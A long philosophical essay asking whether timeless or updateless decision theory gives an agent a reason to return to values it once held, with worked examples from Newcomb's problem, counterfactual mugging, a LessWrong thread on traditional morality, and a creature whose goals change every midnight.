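# Whether timeless or updateless decision theory gives an agent a reason to return to its past values

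## Reflective consistency, the two decision theories, and what returning to past values would mean

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. For most of the field's history, decision theorists assumed that an agent's wants stay the same, but in life they often change. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023) begins with a person who wanted to become a firefighter as a child and now prefers to work as a tax accountant. Suppose a safe, free treatment would fully restore her old wish and remove the new one. Given what she wants now, she should decline, since she would lose a career she likes and gain one she no longer cares about. Some writers have asked whether the way she makes decisions could still give her a reason to accept, or at least to do something for the child she was.

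The question comes from two theories of rational choice, Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) and Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), which readers of the web forum LessWrong were discussing by 2009. Both treat an agent's choice as linked to the choices of other agents who reason in the same way. A person's earlier and later selves seem to belong to that group (a *self* here means the agent during one period, with the values it has then). In a 2011 LessWrong thread, *A funny argument for traditional morality*, one participant suggested that something like TDT might lead an agent back to its past values, but was unsure whether this was right.

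### Value change and learning

Much of what looks like a change in values is only a change in information. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of two lottery tickets, one in each hand. A person has no preference between them until she learns that the left one is this week's winner, and then she wants the left one very much. She wanted a winning ticket all along, and only a preference derived from that wish has changed. Strohmaier and Messerli reserve the term *fundamental* preference change for cases in which the wish itself changes.

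The standard formalism represents values and beliefs separately. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome to represent what the agent values at a given time, and probabilities represent the agent's beliefs. In another example from Strohmaier and Messerli, a student values getting into a university at 20, a wasted application at −10 and not applying at 0, and thinks she has a 40 per cent chance of getting in. Applying has an expected utility of 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2, so she applies. If she learns that her chance is only 20 per cent, the expected utility falls to −4 and she does not apply. If her chance stays at 40 per cent but she comes to value getting in at only 10, the expected utility is −2 and she does not apply either. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, but only the second involves value change, meaning a change in the utility function.

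The distinction determines whether the earlier and later selves disagree. A student who learned that her chances were poor doesn't disagree with her earlier self, who would have made the same choice if she had known this. After a value change, the two selves can share every fact and still disagree. Strohmaier and Messerli concede that someone could explain all apparent changes in fundamental preferences as changes in information. On that view, the accountant differs from the child only in knowing more, so she has no earlier values to return to. They argue against this view, and the rest of the discussion assumes, as they do, that fundamental preferences sometimes change.

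### Preservation, honouring and restoration

"Returning to past values" can mean several things. *Preservation* is acting now to stop one's present values from changing later. For example, the child, at ten, might suspect that she will lose interest in firefighting and join a cadet brigade to keep the interest alive. *Honouring* is spending some effort on a past self's values while keeping one's present ones. The grown woman might still prefer accountancy but give one weekend a month to a volunteer fire crew for the child's sake. *Restoration* is replacing one's present values with those of a past self, as the treatment would do by making the woman want to be a firefighter again.

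Preservation needs no unusual decision theory. By the child's standards a life of tax returns is a worse life, so she has the same sort of reason to prevent it as she has to prevent any other bad outcome. That gives the adult no reason to act, because she does not share those standards. Honouring the child's values would require the adult to give up something she cares about, so an argument for it must identify either something she gets in return or an obligation. Restoration would require more, because she would give up the standards by which she could count anything as a return. Even if the two selves had struck some kind of bargain, she could keep her side by giving her weekends to what the child valued, since keeping an agreement does not normally require adopting the other party's values.

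### Causal and evidential decision theory

The older theories, and the dispute that TDT and UDT were meant to end, are easiest to see in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010), a being called the Predictor sets out two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds $1,000,000 if the Predictor expected the player to take only box B, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. The Predictor has already set the contents and left. It has played a thousand such games and has never been wrong.

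Under causal decision theory, an agent should pick the act with the best expected effects. The expected utility of an act a is the sum, over outcomes o, of u(o) × p(o | â), where the hat means that the probabilities reflect only what the act physically causes. The player cannot change what is in box B. If q is the probability that it is full, taking box B alone is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. So the causal agent takes both boxes and goes home with $1,000. The same reasoning applies to a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Suppose two identical agents are in separate rooms, each with a button marked "give", which sends $300 to the other room, and a button marked "keep", which pays $100 to whoever presses it. Each agent cares only about the money it receives. (Philosophers call such values *indexical* because they refer to the agent's own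 position.) Pressing "keep" adds $100 whatever the copy does, so both causal agents keep, and each leaves with $100 when each would have received $300 if both had given.

Under evidential decision theory, an agent should pick the act it would be gladdest to learn it had performed. The sum becomes u(o) × p(o | a), with ordinary conditional probabilities. If the Predictor is right 99 times in 100, the news "I took only box B" is worth $990,000 and the news "I took both" is worth $11,000, so the evidential agent takes one box. It also presses "give", since its own choice is nearly conclusive evidence about its copy's. But the theory counts correlations of every kind, which can lead the agent to choose badly. Yudkowsky describes a gene that makes people chew gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses. Chewing protects people a little. Among carriers, 89 per cent of chewers die, compared with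 99 per cent of abstainers, and among non-carriers the figures are 8 and 11 per cent. But most chewers are carriers, so learning that it had chewed would be bad news for an evidential agent, and it abstains even though chewing would protect it. Some defenders of the theory deny that it leads to this result, but by their own account their argument also leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

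### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) keeps the causal framework but changes what the agent regards as its choice. A decision procedure is a computation, and the same computation can run in more than one place, just as two calculators can both work out 7 × 8. An agent following TDT chooses the output that would lead to the best outcome if its computation returned it everywhere it runs.

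In Newcomb's problem, the Predictor succeeds by working out what the player's reasoning will yield. The player and the Predictor's model of the player therefore run the same computation, or two computations with the same output. Box B holds the million if that output is "take box B" and is empty if it is "take both", so the player takes box B. The copies in the two rooms also share a computation, so the only possible results are $300 each and $100 each, and both press "give". In the gum case, the agent's decision has no bearing on who carries the gene, so the agent chews. This case matters for the accountant because shared history alone does not produce the kind of link that TDT counts. For that link to exist, her present choice must match the child's *because similar reasoning produces both*. In the literature, "correlated decisions" are choices that match for this reason.

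Even a weak correlation between the Predictor's model and the player's choice can support taking only box B, because the possible gain is much larger than the certain loss. Suppose the model agrees with the player with probability p, and otherwise the contents of box B have nothing to do with the player's choice. Compared with taking both boxes, taking only box B gains $1,000,000 with probability p and forgoes $1,000 for sure, so it has the higher expected payoff whenever p exceeds one in a thousand.

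The agents also don't need to be alike in every way. Yudkowsky imagines two carriers of the gene, Mary and Norman, who each ask whether chewing would be best for them. Mary's calculation is about Mary and Norman's is about Norman, but replacing each name with "I" makes them the same calculation, with the same answer. Mary and Norman want the same sort of thing, each for themselves, whereas the child and the accountant have opposed aims, even though both ask "what would best serve my values?" The 2010 paper does not settle whether two such selves run one computation with different inputs or two different computations, so it is unclear whether the same reasoning applies to them.

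The theory does not involve changing the past. The contents of box B were always going to match the output of the computation, and the player is only now learning what that output is. *Notes on "Can you control the past"* argues that the player as a whole person never controlled the Predictor's earlier move; only the algorithm that the Predictor examined, and that the player still follows, controlled it. By the same standard, the accountant controls the child's choices only through whatever procedure the child was running at the time.

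Many philosophers reject all of this. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, discusses a later theory of the same family and a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The player can see the money and is certain to get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Schwarz therefore holds that taking both is the rational choice, although he grants that people who take one box nearly always leave with the million and most who take both leave with $1,000. For anyone who agrees with him, the link between selves gives the accountant no reason to return to her past values, because the child's choices are over and nothing she does now will affect them. The puzzle exists only for people who find TDT or UDT at least plausible.

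### Dynamic and reflective consistency

The 2011 suggestion relied on the term "reflective consistency", which has a fairly exact meaning. Yudkowsky derives it from an older notion, dynamic consistency. An agent is dynamically consistent if, when the time comes, it carries out the plan it judged best beforehand. Schwarz gives a similar definition in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, on which an agent should be able to rationally settle on a plan in advance if and only if it can rationally carry out the plan at every step.

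A common pair of preferences shows how consistency can fail. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500, but prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. Suppose a bookmaker rolls a hundred-sided die at noon and ends the game on any number above 34. If the game continues, a switch determines at five past twelve whether the player gets the sure $2,400 or the gamble on $2,500. Before noon, the player pays a penny to move the switch to the gamble. If the game continues after the roll, she pays another penny to move it back, so she has spent two pennies to leave the switch where it started. Yudkowsky describes such agents using the philosopher Edward McClennen's phrase "political economy of past and future selves", in which the past self moves first in a game against a successor with its own agenda. Ulysses plays such a game when he has his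 crew tie him to the mast before his ship reaches the Sirens.

Reflective consistency extends the idea from single plans to the whole method of deciding. Yudkowsky defines a decision algorithm as reflectively inconsistent whenever an agent using it wishes she had a different one. His main example is an agent who uses causal decision theory. If she hears about Newcomb's problem before the Predictor examines her, she can see that rewriting herself to take one box would cause the Predictor to fill it, so the rewrite is worth making by her own causal standards. Yudkowsky restricts the test to problems in which the payoff depends on what the agent decides and not on how she came to decide it. This excludes a case in which a powerful being threatens to kill a woman's daughter unless she picks boxes by alphabetical order. She would do well to become an alphabetiser, but this shows nothing wrong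 with how she reasoned before. The restriction would also exclude a case in which a rich eccentric pays people to hold their childhood values.

The accountant resembles Ulysses much more than she resembles the causal agent. A causal agent facing Newcomb's problem wants as much money as possible throughout, and her difficulty lies in her method. Yudkowsky reports that causal theorists argue in their own defence that her preferences never reverse, so she is not obviously dynamically inconsistent. The accountant's preferences have reversed, though her method may be sound. Yudkowsky also applies the test of reflective consistency by the agent's *current* rules. At ten, the child could complain that her future self will decide badly, which gives her a motive to preserve her values. The adult, judging her method and values by her current standards, has no complaint, so she passes the test as an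 accountant.

### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has source code S and receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and it must return an output Y. Dai treats the world as a program that calls S at various points, perhaps inside another agent's prediction. S includes a list of such world-programs and a utility function over the ways they might run. Given X, it works out how those programs would probably run if S returned each possible Y, and returns the Y with the highest expected utility.

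The algorithm leaves out the usual step of updating, in which an agent that sees X discards every possibility that conflicts with X. A UDT agent uses the observation only to learn which of its possible situations it is in, and continues to care about the others. In the original theory, the agent chose one output at a time. Dai later found a case in which agents who did this failed to coordinate with themselves, and changed the rule so that the agent chooses a whole *policy*, which assigns an action to every situation it might face. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) writes out the revised rule. Before taking any input, the agent computes EU(f) for each possible policy f. EU(f) is the sum over possible histories E of M(f, E) × U(E), where M(f, E) is the probability of the history if the agent adopts f and U(E) is its utility. The agent then finds the best policy, f*,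 and on receiving X does f*(X).

The standard illustration is due to Vladimir Nesov, who published it in March 2009 as *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, a perfectly honest being who can predict people's choices, tosses a fair coin. It comes up tails, and Omega asks for $100. Omega explains that on heads it would have handed over $10,000, but only to someone who would have paid on tails. The coin has already landed, the game will never be repeated, and nothing good will come of paying. Before the toss, however, the two policies compare as follows:

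- Pay on tails: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950.
- Refuse on tails: $0.

A UDT agent chooses between these policies from its prior, the probabilities it held before seeing anything, so it pays. Dai's post contains the same problem as a short program, with heads and tails swapped and $100 in the agent's account at the start. There the payer expects to finish with $5,050 and the refuser with $100, again a difference of $4,950. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential agents both refuse, and the answer under TDT "seems undefined". The difficulty for TDT is that an agent can treat its choice as the output of a computation and still accept that the coin came up tails, in which case the $10,000 no longer counts toward its expected payoff.

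UDT is therefore the more promising theory for an agent whose values have changed. The accountant is a little like someone who has seen the coin land tails. Her values have already changed, and anything she now does for the child leaves her worse off, but a policy of loyalty to earlier selves might have looked good from some point before the change. A UDT agent acts on the policy that was best beforehand, regardless of how things turned out, so it might seem bound to stay loyal to its earlier selves.

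### One utility function or two

This analogy has a gap, because in Nesov's problem the self who pays and the self who would have collected want the same thing. Both value dollars on the same scale, so −$100 and $10,000 can go into a single sum. *UDT1.01: The Story So Far*, a 2024 introduction to the theory, makes this assumption explicit. It treats the agent's selves in different situations as players in one large game who share a utility function and only have to coordinate. McAllister's formula likewise contains a single utility function, U, and Dai's algorithm has its utility function written into it from the start. Yudkowsky insists that causal and evidential theorists do not disagree about ends. In his view, they disagree with each other, and he with both, only about which probabilities to attach to consequences.

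A variant of the mugging shows what happens without that assumption. In this variant, the coin decides whether the child's wishes will change. If they change, Omega asks the resulting accountant for $100. If they do not, Omega gives $10,000 to the firefighter's cause, provided that the accountant would have paid. Each self cares only about her own project. The policy of paying is therefore worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000 by the child's utility function and 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50 by the accountant's. Both selves are fully updateless, and neither is wrong about the coin, the prediction or the moment from which to judge. They disagree because UDT ranks policies by a given utility function and has no rule for choosing between two utility functions.

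One could stipulate that the agent always acts on its earliest utility function. Read literally, Dai's design has this effect, since the algorithm keeps maximizing whatever function its programmer gave it. But an agent of that design never changes its values, so the accountant, whose values did change, is not such an agent. One could instead stipulate that the agent acts on its present function, in which case the past self gets something only if the present self gains by it. Later writers have proposed versions of UDT in which the utility function may vary. Each of these is an addition to the theory and needs its own defence.

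*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that the intuitions behind these theories amount to something like "cooperating with your past self", and that this consideration does not belong to decision theory proper. If so, the accountant may still owe the child something, but the obligation would rest on a principle of loyalty to one's earlier selves, which neither TDT nor UDT proves. Whether she has a reason to honour the child's values, let alone restore them, will depend on details the example leaves out: what the child did for her, what the child could foresee, and whether her own values give her any stake in the answer.

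## The believer's argument for returning to inherited morals

*A funny argument for traditional morality* reports a conversation between two brothers, one of them a devout Christian. With the help of the other, who wrote the post, the Christian worked out why it might be good for the author to follow Christian deontology, a morality of fixed duties and prohibitions. The argument does not depend on God's existence or on the truth of any Christian doctrine. It concerns only where the author's values came from and how he might protect them. It has seven steps:

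1. Many of the author's moral values come from his upbringing and not from his biology, since biologically similar people in other places and periods have different ideas of right and wrong.
2. So many of his values came from the society that raised him.
3. Christianity strongly influenced that society's values, and many of its central prohibitions come from Christian tradition.
4. Plenty of people would like to alter his values slightly, without his noticing, to suit their own ends.
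5. His values may also drift, and most drift is harmful by the standard of the values he has now.
6. A good way to counter this is to keep pulling his values back toward their original source, as long as the source does not change. A book, for example, does not change.
7. He should therefore edit his values to match Christianity more closely.

### Which steps the conclusion depends on

The first three steps are historical and only identify the source of the values. One commenter doubted they could judge the argument reliably while it contained the word "Christianity", so they restated it without the word. In this version, a person learns values from a society that derived them from some tradition. Most later changes to those values are harmful by the values' own standard, and returning to a reliable statement of the tradition undoes the harm. The same reasoning would apply to someone raised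 in any other tradition.

The historical steps are also vague. Another commenter pointed out that "many of my moral values" could mean 1 per cent of them or 99 per cent, and that the argument is much stronger if it means 99. This commenter recognised only about three of the Ten Commandments as personal values, and concluded that step 3 was false in their own case.

Step 5 is the only step that makes a value judgement about change. One participant thought the argument would survive without it, because step 4 already describes a threat. Another replied that the existence of people who want to edit one's values is a fact, and that calling it a threat assumes the editing would be bad. The reply seems right. Step 5 also contains a qualification, "from the perspective of my current values", which matters a great deal later. Another commenter observed that the same drift would be beneficial from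 the perspective of the values it produced.

Step 6 attracted the most criticism, much of it about whether Christianity has stayed the same. One commenter noted that polygamy, slavery and genocide were normal at various times in the faith's development. Another argued that a text's meaning can change even if its words do not, since after some centuries readers need special training to understand it at all. If the reader may choose among churches and their interpretations, his values can drift through those choices. The author conceded that he perhaps should have left out the remark about a book. He suggested instead that a person could study the history of the religious morality behind his upbringing and try to follow that morality.

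Even if the source never changed, step 6 would still conflict with step 5, which gives the author a reason to protect the values he has *now*. Step 6 would move him toward the values of a tradition, which are different. If he accepts three of the Ten Commandments, for example, adopting the other seven would be a large change, and probably a harmful one by his current standards. One commenter added that it would also serve someone else's agenda, which is the danger described in step 4.

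A commenter called Alicorn suggested writing one's values down, which avoids this problem. A record of his present values would give the author something fixed to return to without requiring him to adopt anything he does not already accept.

### The preservation objection

If the author writes such a record at twenty and his values have changed completely by forty, he will disagree with it when he rereads it. The commenter who had restated the argument without Christianity saw this as its main weakness, since "there's no obvious reason" to prefer the original values once a person's values have drifted. The argument may show that someone who already follows a tradition should keep following it, but it does not show that anyone else should adopt it or return to it.

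The same commenter thought the problem less serious in practice, because people rarely lose all their values at once. A man who still cares about honesty, but has become careless about small lies at work, may be embarrassed when he reads his old record. His surviving values then give him a reason to change back. The commenter therefore accepted a weak version of the conclusion, that following a reliable statement of the original values is usually beneficial, other things being equal. This argument would not apply to the accountant who once wanted to fight fires, if no trace of that wish remains.

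The author seems to have accepted a similar limit. When another participant asked why anyone needs an eternal morality, he replied that nobody does. He said the post was about protecting the values a person happens to have, and those of the person's past selves "if you care about them". The seven steps give someone who does not care about their past selves no reason to restore those selves' values.

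### Two measures of stability

A person might care about his past values because he also wants his values to stay stable. A commenter distinguished two forms this wish could take. Let v(t) be the strength of some value at time t. The person might want to minimise the total change over time, which is the integral of |dv/dt|, or the distance from where he stood at some chosen date t₀, which is the integral of |v(t) − v(t₀)|.

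The two measures give different advice once a value has moved. Suppose that the author's concern for honesty had a strength of 10 when he was twenty and has a strength of 7 at forty, so that it has moved by 3 units. He is considering two plans for the next ten years. He could stay at 7, or he could move back by one unit a year for three years and then remain at 10. With t₀ set at age twenty, the plans compare as follows:

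| Plan for the next ten years | Total change | Distance from the starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at 7 | 0 | 3 × 10 = 30 |
| Return to 10 over three years | 3 | ½ × 3 × 3 = 4.5 |

If he wants to minimise total change, he should stay where he is, because going back would be a second change. The 3 units he has already moved count equally against both plans, so they don't affect the choice. If he wants to minimise his distance from the starting point, he should return.

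At twenty, before any drift, he would not have noticed which of the two wishes he had. Keeping the value at 10 scores zero on both measures, so either wish would lead him to resist change. His efforts to preserve his values are not evidence that he would want them back after losing them. The difference is especially important when drift is slow, because a loss of 0.15 units a year is easy to miss but adds up to 3 units in twenty years. As the commenter put it, if the guards' only task is to prevent change, they will protect the new values once they wake up.

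The distance measure also depends on the choice of t₀, which the commenter called arbitrary. If the author sets t₀ at forty instead of twenty, staying at 7 scores 0 and returning to 10 scores 25.5, so he should stay.

The commenter concluded that the argument for traditional morality works only for people who want to stay close to a fixed starting point. The commenter suspected that most people do not want this, since so few try to return to their past values. This is modest evidence, because some people may not notice that they have drifted and others may not know how to go back. The rarity of such attempts is also what one would expect if most people had no general wish for stability.

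Anyone who wants to stay close to the values he held at twenty has an ordinary reason to return to them. That wish is one of his *present* values, so even a causal decision theorist would act on it. TDT and UDT could make a difference only to someone without that wish.

### Values that refer to values

The same commenter doubted whether a wish for stable values makes sense. A wish to preserve all of one's values, including that wish, refers to itself, and self-reference often causes problems. For example, a value that consists in not having that very value looks paradoxical, and a value that consists only in having itself looks empty. The commenter was not sure that anyone could turn such values into a consistent decision procedure.

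One could avoid self-reference by sorting values into levels. Level-0 values, such as a wish that people tell the truth, would concern only the outside world. Values on each higher level could also concern values on lower levels. A person could have a level-1 wish to preserve all his level-0 values. But nothing would stop the level-1 wish from drifting unless he had a level-2 wish to preserve it, and so on without end. The commenter asked whether people can hold an infinite chain of such wishes.

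The first of the author's two answers was that holding a value usually gives a person a reason to keep it. A man who cares about honesty can foresee that he would tell more lies if he stopped caring, and he already regards those lies as bad. He will therefore act as if he also wanted to keep caring about honesty, without needing a chain of higher-order desires. This explains well why he would preserve the value, but it gives him no reason to return to it after losing it, because he loses the motive when he stops caring about honesty.

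His second answer was that self-reference is not a problem here. A value ranks possible futures, and whether the agent has a certain value is a fact about a future. Let V assign 1 to every future in which the agent has V, and 0 to every other future. An agent with V would try to keep it. The definition of V mentions V, but a programmer can remove the explicit mention by *quining*, a technique that lets a program reproduce its own text without looking it up. Logicians use the diagonal lemma for the same purpose. An agent could even have a value that favors futures in which the agent lacks that value. It would behave strangely, since it would try to get rid of the value, but its choices would be consistent.

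The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true." If it is true, then it is not true, and if it is not true, then it is true. "This sentence is true" also refers to itself but is not paradoxical, so self-reference alone does not produce a contradiction. With values, even the negative version produces no contradiction, because an agent can have a value without satisfying it. An agent that wants to lack a certain want can still have that want and be dissatisfied, just as a smoker can crave cigarettes and want to be rid of the craving.

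An agent could therefore want to preserve all of its values, or to return to them, despite the commenter's worry, but it also might not want to.

### The reply from timeless decision theory

The author made his suggestion about TDT in reply to a commenter named torekp, who thought the argument had merit but should have a different conclusion. Christianity is only one of the influences that shaped a modern person, so torekp recommended returning to a mixture of all of them or, better still, following Alicorn's advice and keeping a written record. Torekp said the record should include the person's acceptance of rational change. The author agreed, but raised a further question. If he always acts as he would earlier have bound himself to act, to what point in his past should his morality return when he first becomes aware of the argument?

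The author did not develop the idea, but he referred back to this reply when the commenter who had proposed the two measures remarked on how few people try to return to their past values. When the commenter did not see the connection, the author explained that the reply showed a possible reason to return "once you approach TDT-ish reflective consistency", even for someone who does not want to return now. He added that he was not sure it was correct.

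The author stated only a rule and a question. A full argument for restoration would need something like the following premises:

1. An agent should do whatever it would have committed itself to doing at an earlier time, had it been able to.
2. The agent used to have values A, and it now has values B.
3. By the standard of A, the change to B was harmful. The earlier self, had it been able to, would have committed the agent to going back to A after any such change.
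4. Premise 1 applies even when the earlier and present selves have different values.
5. Therefore, the agent should now replace B with A.

**Premise 1** is the rule that the author stated. It is closer to UDT than to TDT, which gives no clear answer in counterfactual mugging. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* calls such a rule "generalized precommitment" and motivates it with a case of blackmail. Omega threatens to make something public unless the agent pays $100. Making the threat is slightly bad for Omega, so Omega would not have made it without predicting that the agent would pay. An agent that had committed in advance to refusing would never have received the threat. It therefore seems sensible to do, as a general policy, whatever it would have been good to have committed to. The essay adds that the meaning of "good" is not yet clear. This hardly matters in the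 blackmail case, because the agent wants to keep its money and its secret both before and after the threat. After a change of values, "good" could mean good by A or good by B.

Premise 3 depends on what the earlier self was like. If that self accepted rational change, as torekp recommended, it would not have committed the agent to undoing changes that came from good reasoning. One commenter expected most future changes in their morality to correct errors, and would trust their later self if the two disagreed. Another suggested that people may value letting those around them influence their values, since most would refuse to have this openness removed. A third pointed out that some people, such as those with depression, may want to drift away from their current outlook. Earlier selves with these attitudes would not have made a blanket commitment to return.

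Even a self that opposed all change might not have asked for restoration. If the author at twenty wanted above all to tell fewer lies, he could have been satisfied with honouring, in which his forty-year-old self avoided lying for his sake without caring about honesty. He would have had reason to insist on restoration if he expected honouring to be unreliable, or if he cared about motives as well as conduct. A believer may well care about motives, since he may want his older self to love God and not merely go to church.

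Even if all the premises were true, the argument might not lead to Christianity. The earlier selves in premise 1 are the author's own, and he may never have held most of the values in Christian tradition. Going back through his past would take him to what he valued as a teenager or a child, but not to the values of the people who shaped his society. It is also unclear how far back he should go, because at ten he might have objected to the values he had at twenty.

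**Premise 4** is the least secure because the author's suggestion requires keeping to earlier values, while the standard cases for TDT and UDT support only keeping to earlier plans. In Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, the agent who carries out the plan wants the same thing as the agent who would have made it. In the variant with the firefighter and the accountant, the two want different things, and UDT did not settle whose utility function should count.

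Reflective consistency doesn't give an agent a reason to return to its past values either, because the agent applies that test using its current values. An agent whose values have changed from A to B judges itself by B, and B gives it no reason to want A back.

Premise 4 therefore needs support from the details of a case. The changed agent might owe its earlier self something, or it might gain something because its earlier self expected loyalty, as in a scenario that another commenter linked to in *A funny argument for traditional morality*. The next cases test the step from earlier plans to earlier values under different conditions, starting with a creature whose goals change every midnight.

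## A creature whose goals change every midnight

In an essay on decision theory and dynamic inconsistency, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines a creature that pursues its goals sensibly each day but acquires completely new ones every midnight. On Monday it tries to create as much art and beauty as it can. On Tuesday it tries to create joy and happiness, and on Wednesday it wants something else, perhaps knowledge. Suppose that it keeps its memories and its way of making decisions, so that only its utility function changes. Suppose also that nobody is manipulating it and that none of Monday's love of art remains on Tuesday.

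On Monday, Christiano writes, the creature would prefer to preserve its values by stopping the coming change, and it would probably do so if it could. On Tuesday it is not irrational to pursue joy, and it has no special reason to "wind back the clock" and return to Monday's projects. He considers it a matter of semantics whether the creature is one agent or a series of agents, one per day. (Below, "Monday" and "Tuesday" refer to the selves of those days.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* takes a similar view of extreme cases. If a person is so fragmented over time that she has no lasting, large-scale concerns, inconsistent choices may be inevitable for her. The philosophical puzzles about dynamic choice concern people who do have such concerns and still serve them badly.

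The creature is unstable, since on every day of the week it would change itself if it could. But this does not support the 2011 suggestion that reflective consistency might call for a return to past values. Freezing its values at joy on Tuesday would make the creature just as stable as going back to art and freezing them there, and by Tuesday's standards joy is far better. Christiano says that instability implies, by definition, a wish to change oneself, but gives the creature on Tuesday no further reason to help its Monday or Wednesday self.

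### The exception for correlated choices

Christiano does allow exceptions. The selves could all gain by helping one another. He thinks ordinary coordination is impossible, because causes run only from each self to the next, but Tuesday may believe that its own decision is correlated with Monday's. If the correlation is strong enough, and preventing value change would be expensive, Tuesday does best by being kind to Wednesday and leaving it well placed to pursue whatever it turns out to want. (He also considers a Tuesday that repays Monday because Monday predicted its conduct.)

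An example with illustrative numbers, which are not Christiano's, helps show how strong is strong enough. Each self has 10 units of effort, and each unit it spends on its own goal yields one unit of that goal. Each day also brings one opportunity to advance each other self's goal, in which 3 units of effort yield 9 units of that goal. On Tuesday, for instance, the creature might walk past a damp church whose frescoes it could save with a few hours of work. Once it has used an opportunity, further effort on that goal yields one unit for one. Each self cares only about how much of its own goal is achieved, on whatever day.

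Suppose Tuesday is deciding whether to honour Monday by saving the frescoes, and does not know whether Monday did anything for joy. Let p be the probability that Monday helped, given that Tuesday helps, and q the probability that Monday helped, given that Tuesday does not. In units of joy, the two choices are worth:

- Help: 7 + 9p
- Do not help: 10 + 9q

Helping is better when 9(p − q) is more than 3, so Tuesday's help must raise the probability that Monday helped by more than one third. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, helping is worth 14.2 and not helping 11.8. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.4, helping is worth 12.4 and not helping 13.6, so Tuesday should spend its effort on joy even though the two choices are still correlated.

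This is an instance of a rule that Oesterheld (2017) derives in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* for two agents who can each give up a small reward to give the other a larger one. An agent should cooperate when the other's gain exceeds its own loss divided by p − q. With perfect correlation, any gain larger than the loss is enough. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, the gain must exceed five thirds of the loss, which here is 5 units.

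A causal decision theorist would never help on these grounds, because nothing done on Tuesday affects what happened on Monday. The motive therefore comes from the kind of link that TDT and UDT recognise. It is still an ordinary selfish motive in one respect, because on Tuesday the creature works on art in order to have more joy and never starts to care about art.

### Helping the past and helping the future

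The calculation assumed that the Tuesday self's helping the Monday self is evidence that the Monday self helped the Tuesday self. It is not obvious why it would be, since the Tuesday self would be helping an earlier self and the Monday self would have been helping a later one. The Monday choice most like saving the frescoes is whether to honour Sunday's goals, not Tuesday's.

The resemblance is close in Christiano's own example, where the creature's Tuesday self is kind to its Wednesday self. Oesterheld describes a similar arrangement, which he calls a "donation ladder". Each player on a long list chooses between $2 for herself and $5 for the next player. The players reason alike and do not know their positions, so a player who gives can expect that the player before her has also given. Oesterheld applies this to one person's selves over time. Someone who cares only about her present experiences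 could still benefit her future selves, because doing so makes it more likely that her past selves benefited her.

So the correlation argument, as Christiano and Oesterheld give it, supports providing for one's successors. A Tuesday self that takes it seriously might save money for Wednesday's self and do nothing for Monday's.

Tuesday might have a general policy of helping neighbouring selves whenever a bargain comes up. Finnveden observes in *Asymmetric ECL* that broad resolutions, such as being more inclined to help other value systems, have clear counterparts for agents with different values. If Monday and Tuesday both decide whether to help neighbouring selves in general, then Tuesday's saving the frescoes is some evidence that Monday was generous too. With bargains in both directions, the policy gives up 6 units and gains up to 18, so the threshold is still one third. But Tuesday has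 to decide this broad question rather than whether to help only its successors, a narrower policy that would give up fewer units and resemble Monday's choice more closely.

Tuesday's self could instead be rewarded by Wednesday's self. If Tuesday honours Monday, this suggests that Wednesday will honour Tuesday, since Wednesday will face the same question about the self before it. The arithmetic is the same, except that p and q are now probabilities that Wednesday helps. This seems to be the most natural way for correlated choice to provide a reason to honour the past, and that reason depends entirely on the future.

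Neither version favors Monday for having been the same creature. Christiano says explicitly that sharing the same cells has no decision-theoretic significance. If a stranger's choices matched Tuesday's equally well, and the stranger's goals were as easy to serve, the stranger would have just as good a claim. Oesterheld also argues that a cooperator can safely exclude those who do not reason this way, because every other cooperator knows that the exclusion will never apply to her. The child who wanted to fight fires had presumably never thought about correlated decisions, so she would be excluded.

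### What if every self returned?

Judged by its Tuesday goals, the creature loses 3 units if it honours Monday's goals. It loses all 10 if it restores Monday's values, because it then spends the whole day on art. If the most it can gain in return is help worth 9, restoration always leaves it worse off, even with perfect correlation.

Someone might reply that a self willing to restore its predecessor's values could hope for more than 9 in return, since perhaps every self would do well if they all followed the rule "return to your predecessor's values". Suppose there are three days, starting with Monday. Tuesday takes up Monday's values and works for art. Wednesday's predecessor now values art, so Wednesday works for art too, and all 30 units of effort go to art. The table shows how much of each goal is achieved under this rule and two others.

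| Rule | Art (Monday) | Joy (Tuesday) | Knowledge (Wednesday) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve your own goal | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Spend 3 units on your predecessor's goal | 19 | 16 | 7 |
| Return to your predecessor's values | 42 | 0 | 0 |

(Art reaches 42 and not 30 because Tuesday and Wednesday each turn 3 of their units into 9.)

Monday would welcome universal return. Judging by its own values, Tuesday would reject it because it leaves joy with nothing, and would prefer partial honouring, which raises joy from 10 to 16. Universal return gives every self the same instruction, which is to serve the first self's values. Oesterheld discusses a player called Dennis who hopes to adopt the policy "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The same reasoning would lead another player, Dana, to a policy that exempts Dana. Similarly, the reasoning that would lead Monday to recommend a return to Monday's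 values would lead Tuesday to recommend that every later self stay loyal to joy.

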